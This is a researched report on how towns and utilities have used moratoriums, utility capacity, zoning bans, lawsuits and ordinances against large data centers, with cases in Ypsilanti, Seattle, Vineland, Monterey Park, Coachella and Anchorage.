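The authority's main concern was wastewater. It buys its drinking water from the much larger Great Lakes Water Authority, which told Bridge Michigan that it wasn't considering a moratorium of its own. But the Ypsilanti authority runs its own sewage treatment plant. The plant can handle 51 million gallons per day, and all but 5 million is already allocated, according to Doug Winters, the township's attorney. Luther Blackburn, the authority's executive director, told Planet Detroit that about 4 to 5 million gallons per day was unallocated.

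The university and Thor Equities, a real estate company, each wanted service for a large project. The university's center could use 0.5 mgd of water. Thor was planning a $1 billion data center in Augusta Township. Bridge Michigan reports that it could use 3 mgd, but Planet Detroit, citing the news site MLive, puts it at 1 mgd.

By Bridge Michigan's figures, the two projects would use a combined 3.5 mgd. Winters assumed that half of this would return as wastewater, which would be 1.75 mgd, or about a third of the plant's spare capacity. Most of the rest would presumably evaporate during cooling. Experts told Bridge Michigan that only 20 to 30 percent of the water would return, which would be 0.7 to 1.05 mgd.

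| Projects | Water use | Wastewater if 20–30% returns | Wastewater if 50% returns | Share of 5 mgd spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University only | 0.5 mgd | 0.10–0.15 mgd | 0.25 mgd | 2–5% |
| University, and Thor at 1 mgd | 1.5 mgd | 0.30–0.45 mgd | 0.75 mgd | 6–15% |
| University, and Thor at 3 mgd | 3.5 mgd | 0.70–1.05 mgd | 1.75 mgd | 14–35% |

None of these estimates supports the township's strongest warnings. Stumbo said that two large data centers "could take our capacity just like that", and Winters said they could stop all other building in the township until the authority expanded the plant. But by Winters's own figures, the plant would have 3.25 mgd left, enough for 13,000 homes if each sends 250 gallons a day to the sewer. Even if all the water the two projects used became sewage, the plant would have 1.5 mgd left.

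Still, the authority had reasons to study the matter. Its last wastewater master plan dates from 2018. Daily averages don't show whether particular sewer lines can carry the flow, or what happens at peak times. Blackburn said the wastewater's temperature and contaminants were also unknown.

The university's own estimates have also risen. In 2025 the authority was using a figure of 200,000 gallons a day. That increased to 500,000, and by November 2026 the university estimated up to 650,000 at full size.

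The final amount depends largely on the cooling system. In July the university's president wrote to Representative Debbie Dingell that the project was moving away from evaporative cooling and exploring a closed-loop system, which could nearly eliminate daily water use for cooling (Grasso, 2026). In November the university was still comparing systems, including one that would use reclaimed wastewater. A closed-loop building would put little strain on the treatment plant, but the moratorium also blocks the sewer connection the building would need for its bathrooms.

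### The university's legal argument

The university sent its letter to the authority on April 21, the day before the vote, and threatened legal action. It argued that a utility must document a problem before it suspends service and that the authority had documented none. In 2025, Blackburn had confirmed that the authority could supply the 200,000 gallons a day that the university then wanted. Sean Knapp, the authority's director of service operations, had told Planet Detroit that the system was operating below capacity and adding the center would help reduce overall costs.

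The university also called the moratorium discriminatory. It wrote that the authority was singling out data centers "by label rather than by utility impact", while other new customers could connect and use up the same spare capacity. For example, a food processing plant that sends 1 million gallons a day to the sewer could still apply, but a data center that sends a tenth as much could not. The university said the capacity studies were a pretext.

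Blackburn declined to discuss possible litigation but told 404 Media that he believed the authority had "acted lawfully and in accordance with industry best practices". The moratorium is temporary, doesn't name the university, and applies to Thor's project as well. Sarah Mills, who directs an energy center at the University of Michigan, told Bridge Michigan that it was "rational" for local officials to check whether they could serve new customers.

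The American Water Works Association, an organization of water utilities and professionals, has warned that data centers' water use is hard to predict and recommends studying each site. That gives the authority a reason for its studies, but it also supports the university's request that the authority assess its project individually instead of stopping a whole category of projects.

The township's public statements are probably the authority's biggest legal problem. Two weeks before it asked for the moratorium, the township board had opposed the project anywhere in the township, partly because of the weapons research. A judge could conclude that the moratorium's real purpose was to stop the project. The authority's best answer would be a finished study showing a specific limit on what its plant or pipes can handle.

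The moratorium ends in April 2027 unless the authority extends it, and the university doesn't expect to start construction until late 2027. So the moratorium alone may not delay the opening. It could still complicate planning, because the university wants to finish the design between January and July 2027, and its choice of cooling system depends partly on how much water it can get.

### From water to electricity

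In August 2026, the university chose a 124-acre site on Textile Road, near the Huron River. Township leaders had preferred a site near Willow Run Airport before they came to oppose the project at any site. The university said contamination and complicated property issues made Willow Run impractical.

The project also needs a new DTE substation on another 20 acres. On August 18 the township board unanimously adopted a 180-day moratorium on major electrical infrastructure. The substation would supply 110 MW, as much power as the township uses now, according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township passes moratorium on new major electric infrastructure* (2026). It might also require new transmission corridors and towers (Gardner, *Ypsilanti Township eyes moratorium on power transmission to slow U-M data center*, 2026).

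This is one 180-day moratorium, though some coverage makes it look like two. *Ypsilanti Township fight over U-M computing center intensifies with moratorium* (LeClaire, 2026) calls the same measure a "pause on construction", but the township has no authority to pause construction of the university's own buildings.

The electrical moratorium targets DTE, a private company that lacks the university's exemption from zoning. The township asked for studies of noise and of how the new equipment would affect existing customers (404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*). DTE said it was reviewing the measure and would work with both sides. But its duty to serve the university could conflict with the township's rules on where it can build, and state regulators or a court might then have to decide which takes priority. This moratorium expires in mid-February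 2027, also well before construction is due to start.

The university's Board of Regents voted 7–1 on November 19 to approve $785 million in construction costs. It also committed $5 million over five years to the Ypsilanti area. Paul Brown, the only regent to vote no, had urged the university in August to stop work on the site because it hadn't properly consulted the people most affected, according to Giella (2026), in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*. After the vote, the township said it would sue (Samilton (2026), in *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township*). Winters argues that the university has exceeded its autonomy under the state constitution. If a court agreed, the township might be able to apply its zoning to the project and would depend less on the water authority.

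Funding is also uncertain. The university's budget includes $300 million from Los Alamos, but a Los Alamos spokesperson told Newsweek that each activity would need a separate agreement. The spokesperson also said the classified computing center wasn't in the future budget plans of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees the laboratory.

Campaigners have tried to spread the idea of a water moratorium. Action Network's *Urge Great Lakes Water Authority, South Huron Valley Utility Authority* asks residents to write to three other Michigan water systems and mentions a planned Google data center.

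### Seattle's emails and its emergency ordinance

Seattle controls its zoning and owns its electric utility, Seattle City Light. On April 10, 2026, The Seattle Times reported that four companies had asked City Light about power for five large data centers. The data centers would together draw up to 369 MW, about a third of the city's average use, according to GeekWire. That is nearly ten times what the area's 30 or so existing data centers could draw at full capacity. The companies hadn't formally applied for service. City Light had signed nondisclosure agreements with them, so residents didn't know the exact sites.

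The climate group 350 Seattle, the activist group Troublemakers, and the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America organized an email campaign. The three groups had been holding public discussions about AI since the previous fall. By late May, people had sent city leaders 93,270 emails, according to Ben Jones of 350 Seattle (Sundberg, 2026, *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash*). Far fewer people may have taken part, since one person could write to the mayor and each council member.

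Mayor Katie Wilson responded within days of the campaign's start, saying in an April statement that the city hadn't permitted any new data centers and was exploring a moratorium. Jones said council members had repeatedly told the campaigners that the number of messages motivated them to act. One company backed out in April, and by late May only Equinix and Prologis remained, with three possible projects: two in SoDo, an industrial district of Seattle, and one in the neighboring city of Tukwila.

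The council unanimously passed an emergency ordinance on June 9, and Wilson signed it on June 11. The ordinance, the City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026), bars the city for 365 days from accepting or processing applications for new data centers. It took effect immediately because of the emergency declaration.

Under the work plan that Washington requires for a full-year moratorium, City Light had to submit its electricity proposal by July 1, 2026, and the city's water utility had until October 30. Proposed zoning rules are due in January 2027, so the council can vote on them by March, three months before the moratorium expires. A plan for community benefits, which could include pollution limits, labor standards and contributions to affordable housing, is due by February 1.

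### Two thresholds in Seattle

Reports give Seattle's size limit as either 10 or 20 megawatts because the city adopted two measures. The council's moratorium covers data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure of electrical capacity. For a data center, one MVA is close to one megawatt. Seattle City Light's pricing policy starts at 10 MVA, according to the utility's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands*.

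| | Council's moratorium | City Light's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | In force since June 11, 2026 | Adopted in July 2026 |
| Size | Data centers above 20 MVA | New or expanded service of 10 MVA or more |
| Area | Seattle | City Light's whole service area, including parts of Tukwila, Burien, Renton and other cities |
| Effect | Stops permit applications | Sets prices and conditions for service |

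A 15 MVA data center can still apply for a permit in Seattle, but it must accept City Light's special terms. An existing data center can also expand by up to 20 MVA during the moratorium. Eddie Lin, the ordinance's main sponsor, said the city wanted to protect smaller data centers that serve 911 call centers, hospitals and universities (Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*). The five proposed data centers averaged 74 MW, well above both limits.

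City Light already charged customers the cost of installing new service, as its policy on *Service Installations* (2026) sets out. Under the July policy, large data centers also pay higher rates that reflect what it costs City Light to buy and deliver the extra power. They must sign an agreement accepting full financial responsibility for the infrastructure they need, for as long as the contract lasts. City Light connects them only once it has enough power and equipment, and they must cut their use when demand peaks.

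These terms are meant to protect existing customers, but those customers' bills are rising. In June, City Light proposed two successive 9.5 percent rate increases (KIRO 7's *Seattle City Light proposes back-to-back 9.5% rate hikes* (2026)), and by late July the city had approved a 9.5 percent increase (KIRO 7's *Seattle City Light customers hit with rate hikes* (2026)), although none of the five proposed data centers was using power yet.

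### Refusing service or charging more for it

Other city-owned electric utilities set special terms for large customers. In October 2025 the city council in Colorado Springs, Colorado, approved rules for customers that use more than 10 MW. These customers must sign a ten-year contract, provide collateral and cover all the extra costs of supplying them, according to CPR News' *Colorado Springs Utilities 2026 plan adds requirements for large load power users* (2025). Such terms, known as large-load tariffs, have become much more common since early 2025 (Martucci, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, 2026).

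Tacoma, south of Seattle, publishes its rates for new large customers that use less than 10 MW on average. Tacoma Power's *Schedule NLL* (2025) sets them at about 3.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus $7.15 a month for each kilowatt of demand. A data center drawing a steady 8 MW would pay about $227,000 for energy over 30 days and $57,000 for demand, before delivery and other charges. The demand charge is the minimum bill for power, so the utility still gets some income when a customer uses very little. Like Seattle, Tacoma can require these customers to cut their use.

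A utility can reconcile higher prices with its duty to serve more easily than a refusal, because it still offers service and can justify the price by its costs. Higher prices can also be permanent. But they won't keep out a company that can afford them. If Tukwila issues the permits, a developer there could get power from City Light by accepting the terms and waiting until the supply is ready. City Light's queue could still delay the project for years, because new power lines and supplies can take that long to arrange.

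A utility's refusal to provide service can stop a project that isn't subject to local zoning, and it can apply in several municipalities at once, as the Ypsilanti authority's does. But the utility needs a reason related to its own system, and that reason may disappear. For example, the authority could expand its plant, or the university could choose a cooling system that uses almost no water.

Seattle used its zoning authority to stop large projects temporarily and its utility to set the price of serving them. Ypsilanti Township couldn't use zoning against the university, and higher prices would probably not have satisfied the township. The university has already agreed to pay for the substation, and in 2025 the water authority expected the center to lower other customers' costs. The township also objects to the weapons research, the site near the river and the lack of local control, which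 no water or electricity rate would resolve. After the regents approved the project and the $5 million for the area, township officials answered, "We don't want your community benefits", according to the headline of Allnutt's November 23 article (2026).

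## What could residents do about a project already under way?

Most pauses exempt projects that already have permits or complete applications, so nearby residents need another way to stop or change them. Their chances depend largely on how many approvals the developer still needs. In Vineland, New Jersey, construction began before many neighbors knew about the data center, and its first phase is now running. In Monterey Park and Coachella, two cities in Southern California, residents organized while the developers still needed the city council's support, and neither project went ahead.

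### How Vineland approved its data center

Vineland is in southern New Jersey, about 40 miles from Philadelphia. The site's owner first showed interest in building a golf course, then switched to a data center. The Pinelands Preservation Alliance, an environmental group, blames New Jersey's redevelopment law for how late neighbors learn of such changes. A city can adopt a redevelopment plan that allows uses its zoning would otherwise prohibit, and it doesn't have to notify people within 200 feet until a developer later applies to build something specific.

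The Sierra Club (2026), which opposes the project, reports that Vineland's planning board approved a 300 MW, 2.4-million-square-foot data center in June 2024 and that construction began in early 2025. Running all year, 300 MW would supply about 240,000 homes. DataOne, a French company, owns and operates the building. Its tenant, the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius, installs the processors and sells their computing power to Microsoft.

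DataOne's chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, held a town hall in January 2026, about a year after construction began. "You kind of took our voice away," one resident said, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A massive and controversial AI data center is under construction* (2026). Beyney agreed that most new data centers pollute and waste water, but said this one would have almost no net emissions, use no water for cooling and generate 85 percent of its power. He also promised an indoor farm that would give free produce to residents in need. Nebius expects the project to create about 200 permanent jobs and 1,000 during construction.

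Residents won one concession that winter. After they objected to a loan of nearly $6.2 million that the city council had approved in December, DataOne turned it down. The council still gave the company a five-year tax exemption.

The plans kept changing. DataOne cut the floor space to less than 718,000 square feet, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center*, but kept the power at 300 MW or more. That is about three times as much power per square foot as Flexential plans to use in Salisbury, North Carolina. The developers also now expect to take about 8 million gallons of water a year from the city, which is less than 0.3 percent of what the city's water utility supplies.

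### What the $17 billion pays for

The $17 billion figure that news reports often attach to the Vineland data center is the value of Nebius Group's computing contract with Microsoft. Mike Hayes (2026), for example, calls the data center a "$17 billion South Jersey project" in *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*. Nebius said in a securities filing that the agreement, dated September 8, 2025, was worth about $17.4 billion through 2031. It could reach $19.4 billion if Microsoft buys more capacity, according to TechRadar's *Nebius and Microsoft to collaborate on multi-billion AI infrastructure agreement*.

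The data center itself costs less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, estimates in *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) that the part operating in August had 50 MW of computing equipment and had cost $1.9 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, all 300 MW would cost about $11 billion.

### Generators without permits

DataOne first planned to power the site with more than 30 gas engines of a kind common on cruise ships. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection found several deficiencies in the company's air permit application, which DataOne withdrew in May 2026. The company now plans to use fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it. They emit far less pollution that harms the lungs, but could still release more than 2 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year.

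Until the fuel cells are ready, the data center depends on portable gas generators. In August, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone beside the site and found at least 45 of its 62 generators running. None had a permit, according to *New Jersey’s largest data center accused of ‘violating federal law’* (Simon, 2026). Maintenance logs suggest that the first generators started in October 2025. State inspectors said they saw none on a visit that December and didn't notice them until July 29, 2026.

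*The Big Greedy Data Center Next Door* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that Andrew Groetsch, who lives about a mile from the data center, was reading his daughter a bedtime story in September 2025 when a mechanical hum made her windows vibrate. In a lawsuit, residents allege that the county health department cited DataOne for nighttime noise in March 2026.

In August 2026, the city issued two stop-construction orders, alleging that DataOne had begun work on the fuel cells and a 1.5-million-gallon liquefied natural gas tank without approval. Ignoring the orders could cost $2,000 per violation per day. In WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*, DataOne said that it had only placed equipment under its approved site plan and didn't expect the pause to delay the project.

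The planning board approved the fuel cells and the tank on August 17, according to *Vineland Planning Board Approves Phase 2 Expansion* (Scott, 2026). A couple of hundred people attended the six-hour hearing, and nobody spoke for the plan during public comment. The vote was 8–1. WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan* reports that board members said they should approve the plan because it followed the zoning and needed no variance (an exception to the rules). John Casadia, who voted no, wanted a thorough study of the environmental effects first.

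On September 22, the state fined DataOne $1.07 million for the generators, its largest ever fine against a data center. It gave the company 45 days to apply for permits and let the generators run in the meantime. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, had said the generators should stop immediately. After reading the order, he said the company was probably "breathing a sigh of relief" (Simon 2026, *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal*).

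The $1.07 million fine is less than three hours of Nebius's income from its Microsoft contract, which averages about $9.5 million a day. DataOne, the landlord, presumably receives only part of that income but still has a strong reason to keep the power on. DataOne said it disagreed with the state but would apply for the permits.

In November it asked the state for permission to run 58 generators full-time until the fuel cells replace them. Regulators are allowing it to do so while they consider the request, according to TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center*. Scott reported in October that the first block of fuel cells was running.

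Residents have also sued three times over the noise. Two neighbors, Scott Montgomery and Michael Gentile, filed a federal class action against DataOne in May, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey Neighbors Sue Over Humming Noise From Data Center*. A judge has refused to dismiss one of the first two suits. Three homeowners filed the third on December 2, also naming Microsoft and Nebius, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents sue Microsoft over data center noise, reduced property values*. They want damages and a halt to operations unless the companies can run the site without harming the neighborhood. Their lawyers think more than 10,000 people could join. Microsoft said it expects its suppliers to follow the law.

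### New Jersey towns choose bans

Residents elsewhere in New Jersey have tried to stop data centers before they get as far as Vineland's did. State law forbids almost all moratoriums, so towns have used their zoning power under the Municipal Land Use Law to amend their zoning and ban data centers permanently. Medford Township adopted its ban in June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Monroe Township, in Gloucester County, had also adopted one by then.

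Brill (2026) reported in November, in *Angry residents in this NJ town are seeking neighboring data center bans*, that a resident of Kenilworth, in northern New Jersey, had formed a group that was warning nearby towns about data centers and persuading some of them to adopt bans. She said she and her neighbors didn't know about the data center in Kenilworth until it was under construction. The other towns' bans can't stop that project.

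*New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit* (McKillop, 2026) reported in July that developers had sued two New Jersey townships over their bans within a month. In one of the suits, Hexa Builders, whose application Monroe had rejected, asks a judge to overturn the township's ban and award the company $300 million. Hexa argues that the ban is arbitrary and that it violates the First Amendment by restricting electronic communications. *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds* (Janoski, 2026) calls the First Amendment argument novel. Hexa's lawyer, Jim Maley, said that nobody had given scientific reasons for the ban and that towns were just copying each other.

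Monroe's lawyer replied that the ban regulates land use regardless of what the servers carry, and that a township may change its zoning because residents object. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August Maley asked the federal judge to send most of the case back to state court. The free-speech argument looks weak, because the ban doesn't depend on what anyone communicates. Hexa's claim that the ban is arbitrary is more typical of zoning disputes and probably the greater risk for Monroe. Monroe has so far defended its ban, unlike Hill County, Texas, which gave up its moratorium after a developer sued.

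### Monterey Park

Monterey Park is a city of about 62,000 people east of Los Angeles. In late 2024 the investment firm HMC StratCap bought a vacant 16-acre office complex there, at 1977 Saturn Avenue, according to Techstrong IT's *California city enacts nation's first permanent data center ban*. The firm proposed a data center of about 250,000 square feet on the site.

Opponents of the data center formed a group called No Data Center Monterey Park in 2025. Rob Hayes (2026) reports in *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC* that Steven Kung, a co-founder of the group, said the data center would have tripled the city's electricity use. Supporters expected the data center to bring in $5 million to $7 million a year in taxes, or about $80 to $110 per resident, and to attract other tenants to a largely empty business park. Stimson reports in *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center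 Ban* that some union workers also backed it.

Monterey Park shelved the data center proposal in December 2025, according to CBS News' *Monterey Park data center ban gets strong support in early returns*, and a moratorium took effect in late January. The city council also voted unanimously to put a permanent ban, Measure NDC, on the June ballot. The council found in the City of Monterey Park's *Resolution No. 2026-R6* (2026) that the measure needed no new environmental study, because the study for a land use plan that voters approved in 2020 already covered its effects. HMC withdrew its application in April, according to The Real Deal's *Monterey Park voters reject data center development* (2026).

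On June 2, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved Measure NDC, a ban on data centers, by 10,321 to 1,362, or 88 percent, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers*. The measure amends the general plan, the long-term policy that a California city's zoning must follow. Monterey Park was the first American city to ban data centers by public vote, five months before voters in many other places decided on their own measures. The city council had already banned them by ordinance, according to Governing, but a later council could have repealed the ordinance, while only another public vote can repeal the measure.

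HMC withdrew its project two months before the vote. The main reason was probably the council's opposition, because HMC still needed the city's approval. But the council had already put the ban on the ballot, so the prospect of losing that vote may also have contributed.

### Coachella

Coachella's dispute began with a plan for a city-run electric utility, which the city had been exploring since 2019. In February 2026 the council approved an agreement that made Stronghold Power responsible for building electrical infrastructure in the area. Stronghold also wanted to build six data centers on about 450 acres, and income from them would support the new utility, according to KVCR News' *Coachella considers moratorium on data centers* (2026).

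Residents began protesting in April, and hundreds came to city hall. Stronghold's chief executive, Scott Bailey, told the council that opponents were spreading "false information". He said the closed-loop cooling system wouldn't use the city's drinking water and that the campus could bring the city more than $20 million a year. Yadira Perez, a council member, said no resident had come to any of the meetings to support the project (*Coachella Considers Halting a Major Data Center Project Amid Protests*, 2026).

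On June 4 the council voted unanimously to end the agreement with Stronghold and pause all data centers for 45 days, the Palm Springs Tribune (2026) reported. The council also told staff to draft a permanent ban. Neighboring Indio adopted a pause around the same time, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Data centers hit the brakes* (2026).

Coachella's council unanimously approved the ban on August 12 and gave it final approval on August 26. KVCR News' *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers* (2026) reports that city leaders cited water supply, electrical infrastructure, noise, water pollution and the city's long-term plans. Before the August 12 vote, Mayor Frank Figueroa said "We're fixing what we created," according to The Riverside Record, acknowledging that the council had caused the problem by approving the utility agreement.

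Ending the agreement was decisive because it removed Stronghold's role in the utility that its data centers were supposed to finance. The ban keeps another developer from proposing something similar, but a future council can repeal it, unlike Monterey Park's ban.

Imperial County, southeast of Coachella, also paused data centers in June, and a developer has challenged that pause in court. Coachella used the same urgency law for its pause, but the city could also end a contract the project depended on.

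### Which tools changed the outcome

| Tool | Vineland | Monterey Park | Coachella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | The state's air permit review ended the plan for gas engines; opponents still want a full impact study | The city relied on an earlier study to put the ban on the ballot | None reported |
| Local approvals | The planning board approved both phases | The city shelved the proposal, and the developer withdrew | The council ended the utility agreement, which stopped the project |
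| Complaints and enforcement | Two stop orders and a $1.07 million fine; the generators still run | None reported | None reported |
| Nuisance lawsuits | Three filed; no order to stop the noise | None reported | None reported |
| Public vote | Not available for zoning in New Jersey | 88 percent voted for a permanent ban | None; the council adopted the ban |
| Negotiated terms | DataOne gave up a city loan and promised a farm and noise barriers | None reported | None reported |

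Neighbors can also appeal a permit, but the deadlines are short. In New Jersey, they generally must sue within 45 days after a planning board publishes notice of its decision. The deadline to appeal Vineland's 2024 approval had therefore passed long before Groetsch heard the hum. The board's vote in August 2026 allowed new appeals, but only over the fuel cells, the gas tank and the other changes in that plan.

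Negotiation works best while a developer still needs a vote it could lose, as Beltline did in Oklahoma City. Vineland's planning board had less leverage because most members believed they had to approve a plan that followed the zoning. Beyney's promises at the town hall bind DataOne only if they are also in a permit or a contract.

Residents can sue for nuisance even after a project has all its local permits, because a building can comply with the zoning and still interfere unreasonably with its neighbors' use of their homes. Such cases are slow, and judges often prefer awarding damages to shutting down a large business. If the fuel cells replace the generators soon, the worst of Vineland's noise may stop before any judge rules, but residents could still seek compensation for the months they have lived with it.

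## What rules do local governments write for data centers?

A moratorium is supposed to end in written rules, which determine much of what a planning board can refuse, as they did in Vineland. The rules vary in length and strictness. Birmingham, Alabama, for example, adopted 20 requirements for hyperscale data centers in June 2026, according to *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate* (Blevins, 2026).

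### Definitions, zones and setbacks

An ordinance first has to define data centers so that staff stop classifying them as warehouses. Many definitions exempt server rooms that support a business on the same site and divide other data centers by size. Some drafts have a middle tier for facilities of 1 to 30 MW and stricter rules for larger ones.

Measuring data center size by floor area drew objections in Tucson, Arizona, as it did in Durham County. In comments that the City of Tucson (2026) published on its draft rules, one person suggested using electricity or water demand instead, or a combination of measures. The same person warned that developers could split ownership of their buildings to avoid a rule that counts buildings under one owner together.

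An operator can also expand a data center after approval by installing more powerful servers in the same building. The City of Paris, Texas, classifies data centers by power, water, cooling and generator capacity, and treats later increases in power or water use as changes to the project. Rules can also fail to cover conversions of existing buildings. In a moratorium ordinance, the City of Savannah noted that developers wanted to turn warehouses of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers.

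Zoning rules limit where data centers can go. Minot Daily News' *Ordinance would regulate data centers* (2026) reports that the planning commission in Minot, North Dakota, approved a draft ordinance in August that would confine them to one large industrial area east of the airport. Such a rule keeps data centers away from most homes, but it works poorly if one zone has a much easier approval process than the others. Scott Edelman, the planning director of Klickitat County, Washington, told Columbia Gorge News that developers "look for the route that provides the simplest planning process."

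Setbacks, or minimum distances from homes or property lines, reduce noise and hide large buildings. They range from 200 feet in Anchorage to the 1,500 feet that planners proposed in Tulsa. Over open ground, sound from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it is about 17 decibels quieter at 1,500 feet than at 200. A setback measured only to the main building can fail if the generators and cooling equipment stand closer to the neighbors.

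### Noise limits and generator tests

Most noise limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. For a deep hum at 63 hertz, A-weighting subtracts about 26 decibels. A 75-decibel hum at that pitch therefore measures about 49 dBA and meets a 50 dBA limit, even though low-pitched sound travels easily through walls and can keep people awake. C-weighting subtracts less than 1 decibel at that pitch, so the same hum would measure about 74 decibels. An ordinance can also set a C-weighted limit, or separate limits for different pitches.

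A noise reading depends on where and when someone takes it. An hourly average can hide short bursts of noise, and a reading on a cool day may miss the cooling fans at full speed. Before approval, a developer can only predict the noise, so the government needs a measurement after the data center opens and a way to enforce the limit.

Backup generators need regular test runs, which many ordinances restrict to daytime on weekdays. But a large campus may have dozens of generators. If it has 60 and tests each one separately for half an hour a month, neighbors hear 30 hours of engine noise a month. Testing several at once takes less time but is louder. Some draft ordinances also require a solid wall around the generators, at least four feet taller than they are.

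Limits on generator testing hours usually exempt emergencies, so the ordinance has to define an emergency. Otherwise, an operator might treat any utility request to use less grid power as an emergency and run its generators. The limits also don't cover generators that supply a site's everyday power, as Vineland's do.

### Utility capacity, cleanup money and disclosure

Many ordinances require studies of how much water and power a project will use, and written confirmation from the utilities that they can supply both. This keeps a council from approving a building that would overload local pipes or power lines. But a utility's confirmation describes its capacity on one date, and two developers may rely on the same spare capacity. The confirmation is more useful if it states the peak demand it covers and expires if the project stalls.

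Decommissioning rules cover what happens when a data center closes. The building may be hard to reuse, and a company created for a single project may have no money left to remove the equipment. Paris, Texas, includes both decommissioning and financial assurance in its standards. Financial assurance is money or a guarantee, such as a bond, that the government can use if the owner doesn't pay. It can be too small if the cost estimate is out of date or assumes a high resale price for the equipment.

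Disclosure rules address the secrecy that angered residents in many places. The Tucson commenter wanted developers to name everyone with an ownership or controlling interest, including those behind shell companies. A rule that applies only to formal applications doesn't reveal negotiations while they are still at an early stage. When East Lansing, Michigan, paused data centers in March, its staff agreed to tell council members about informal inquiries, WKAR (2026) reported. The council could then discuss ending the pause early.

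### Anchorage, Alaska

Anchorage wrote its first data center rules without a moratorium and before anyone had applied to build a large one. The city's existing category, "data processing facility", described a workplace where employees process data, and some zoning districts allowed it by right. According to Must Read Alaska's *Anchorage Assembly Debates Regulations for Data Centers* (2026), Assembly members heard at a work session on February 27, 2026, that a large data center can use as much power as 100,000 households, roughly the number in Anchorage. They also worried about energy shortages and rising utility costs.

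The ordinance's sponsors, Anna Brawley and Daniel Volland, proposed skipping the planning commission's review. They argued that the review would take months and that Anchorage shouldn't have to catch up with developers as Virginia and Ohio had. Broadband Breakfast's *Anchorage Blocks New Data Centers in ‘Residential Zones’* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed the ordinance 10–2. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Anchorage Adopts Framework for Data Centers and Energy-Intensive Uses* (2026) dates the adoption to March 27, less than six weeks after the sponsors introduced the ordinance.

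The ordinance keeps data centers out of residential zones and requires a conditional use permit everywhere else that allows them. The version the sponsors introduced, Anchorage Assembly's *AO No. 2026-27* (2026), contains these main terms:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Definition | At least 20 MW at peak; buildings in different places may count as one facility if they share an owner or operator and a purpose |
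| Size tiers | Small: fewer than 2,000 servers. Large: 2,000 or more |
| Setback | 200 feet from homes and other noise-sensitive uses; the city can waive it for small data centers |
| Noise | A study of noise at peak operation, covering all planned phases |
| Power, water and sewer | A written statement from each utility that it has enough capacity |
| Upgrades | The developer may have to pay for water and sewer improvements |

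The sewer rule is the strictest. If the sewer utility states that the discharge would probably do significant harm, the applicant needs "clear and convincing evidence" to overcome that finding.

The size tiers may not work as intended. A building with fewer than 2,000 servers reaches 20 MW only if it uses more than 10 kilowatts per server, including cooling. Ordinary servers use far less, but a server with eight AI processors, each rated at 700 watts, needs 5.6 kilowatts for the processors alone. The "small" tier would therefore cover mainly dense AI facilities, which could get the setback waived.

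The definition excludes data centers below 20 MW, although one could use as much electricity as nearly 16,000 average American homes. Assembly members discussed lowering the threshold, but the adopted ordinance kept it. The introduced text does not set hours for generator testing or require money for decommissioning. It includes a request for the planning department to recommend further rules.

In June, Anchorage still had only one sizable data center, which rents space to other companies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *After Local Zoning* (2026). Public reports show no large application since then, so nobody has yet tested the ordinance.

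### Hood River, Oregon

The Hood River city council voted unanimously on April 27, 2026, for a moratorium on data centers until December 31, leaving the rules for later. The city had received no applications, but councilor Doug Stepina, who proposed the pause, pointed to the "breakneck speed" of construction elsewhere, Columbia Gorge News reported. He also cited environmental effects and exaggerated promises of jobs.

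Hood River's code had no provisions for data centers. The city was already rewriting it and expected to finish by fall. Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development* reports that no commercial or industrial parcel in the city could hold a standard data center, which needs about 40 acres. Councilor Anna Cavaleri, who voted to have staff draft the pause, called it a solution looking for a problem. But smaller sites can also attract developers, as a 16-acre site in Monterey Park did.

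The Hood River City Council renewed its data center pause in November. The resolution is "largely symbolic", according to Walker in *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council*, but it records the council's concerns about large data centers. Anchorage had rules within weeks because its Assembly passed a short ordinance and left the details for later, while Hood River tied its data center rules to a rewrite of its whole code.

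### Loudoun County, Virginia, and Mason, Michigan

Loudoun County ended by-right approval instead of adopting a moratorium, which Virginia law didn't allow. Unlike Anchorage, it acted only after developers had built many large data centers. Bommarito describes ending by-right approval as the slower alternative. Developers could keep applying under the old rules while the county wrote the new ones. The change lets the county decide on each later project but doesn't remove the data centers it had already allowed.

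Mason, a small city near Lansing, Michigan, used a moratorium to write its rules. In early January 2026, its council voted 4–2 to advance the moratorium and a new zoning district, M-3, although nobody had proposed a data center. The city believed its existing industrial zoning, M-2, was less restrictive than M-3. On February 2, the council adopted the new district, with rules on noise, screening and setbacks, according to WKAR's *Mason passes new rules for data centers over public outcry* (2026). The moratorium ended with the adoption, as planned.

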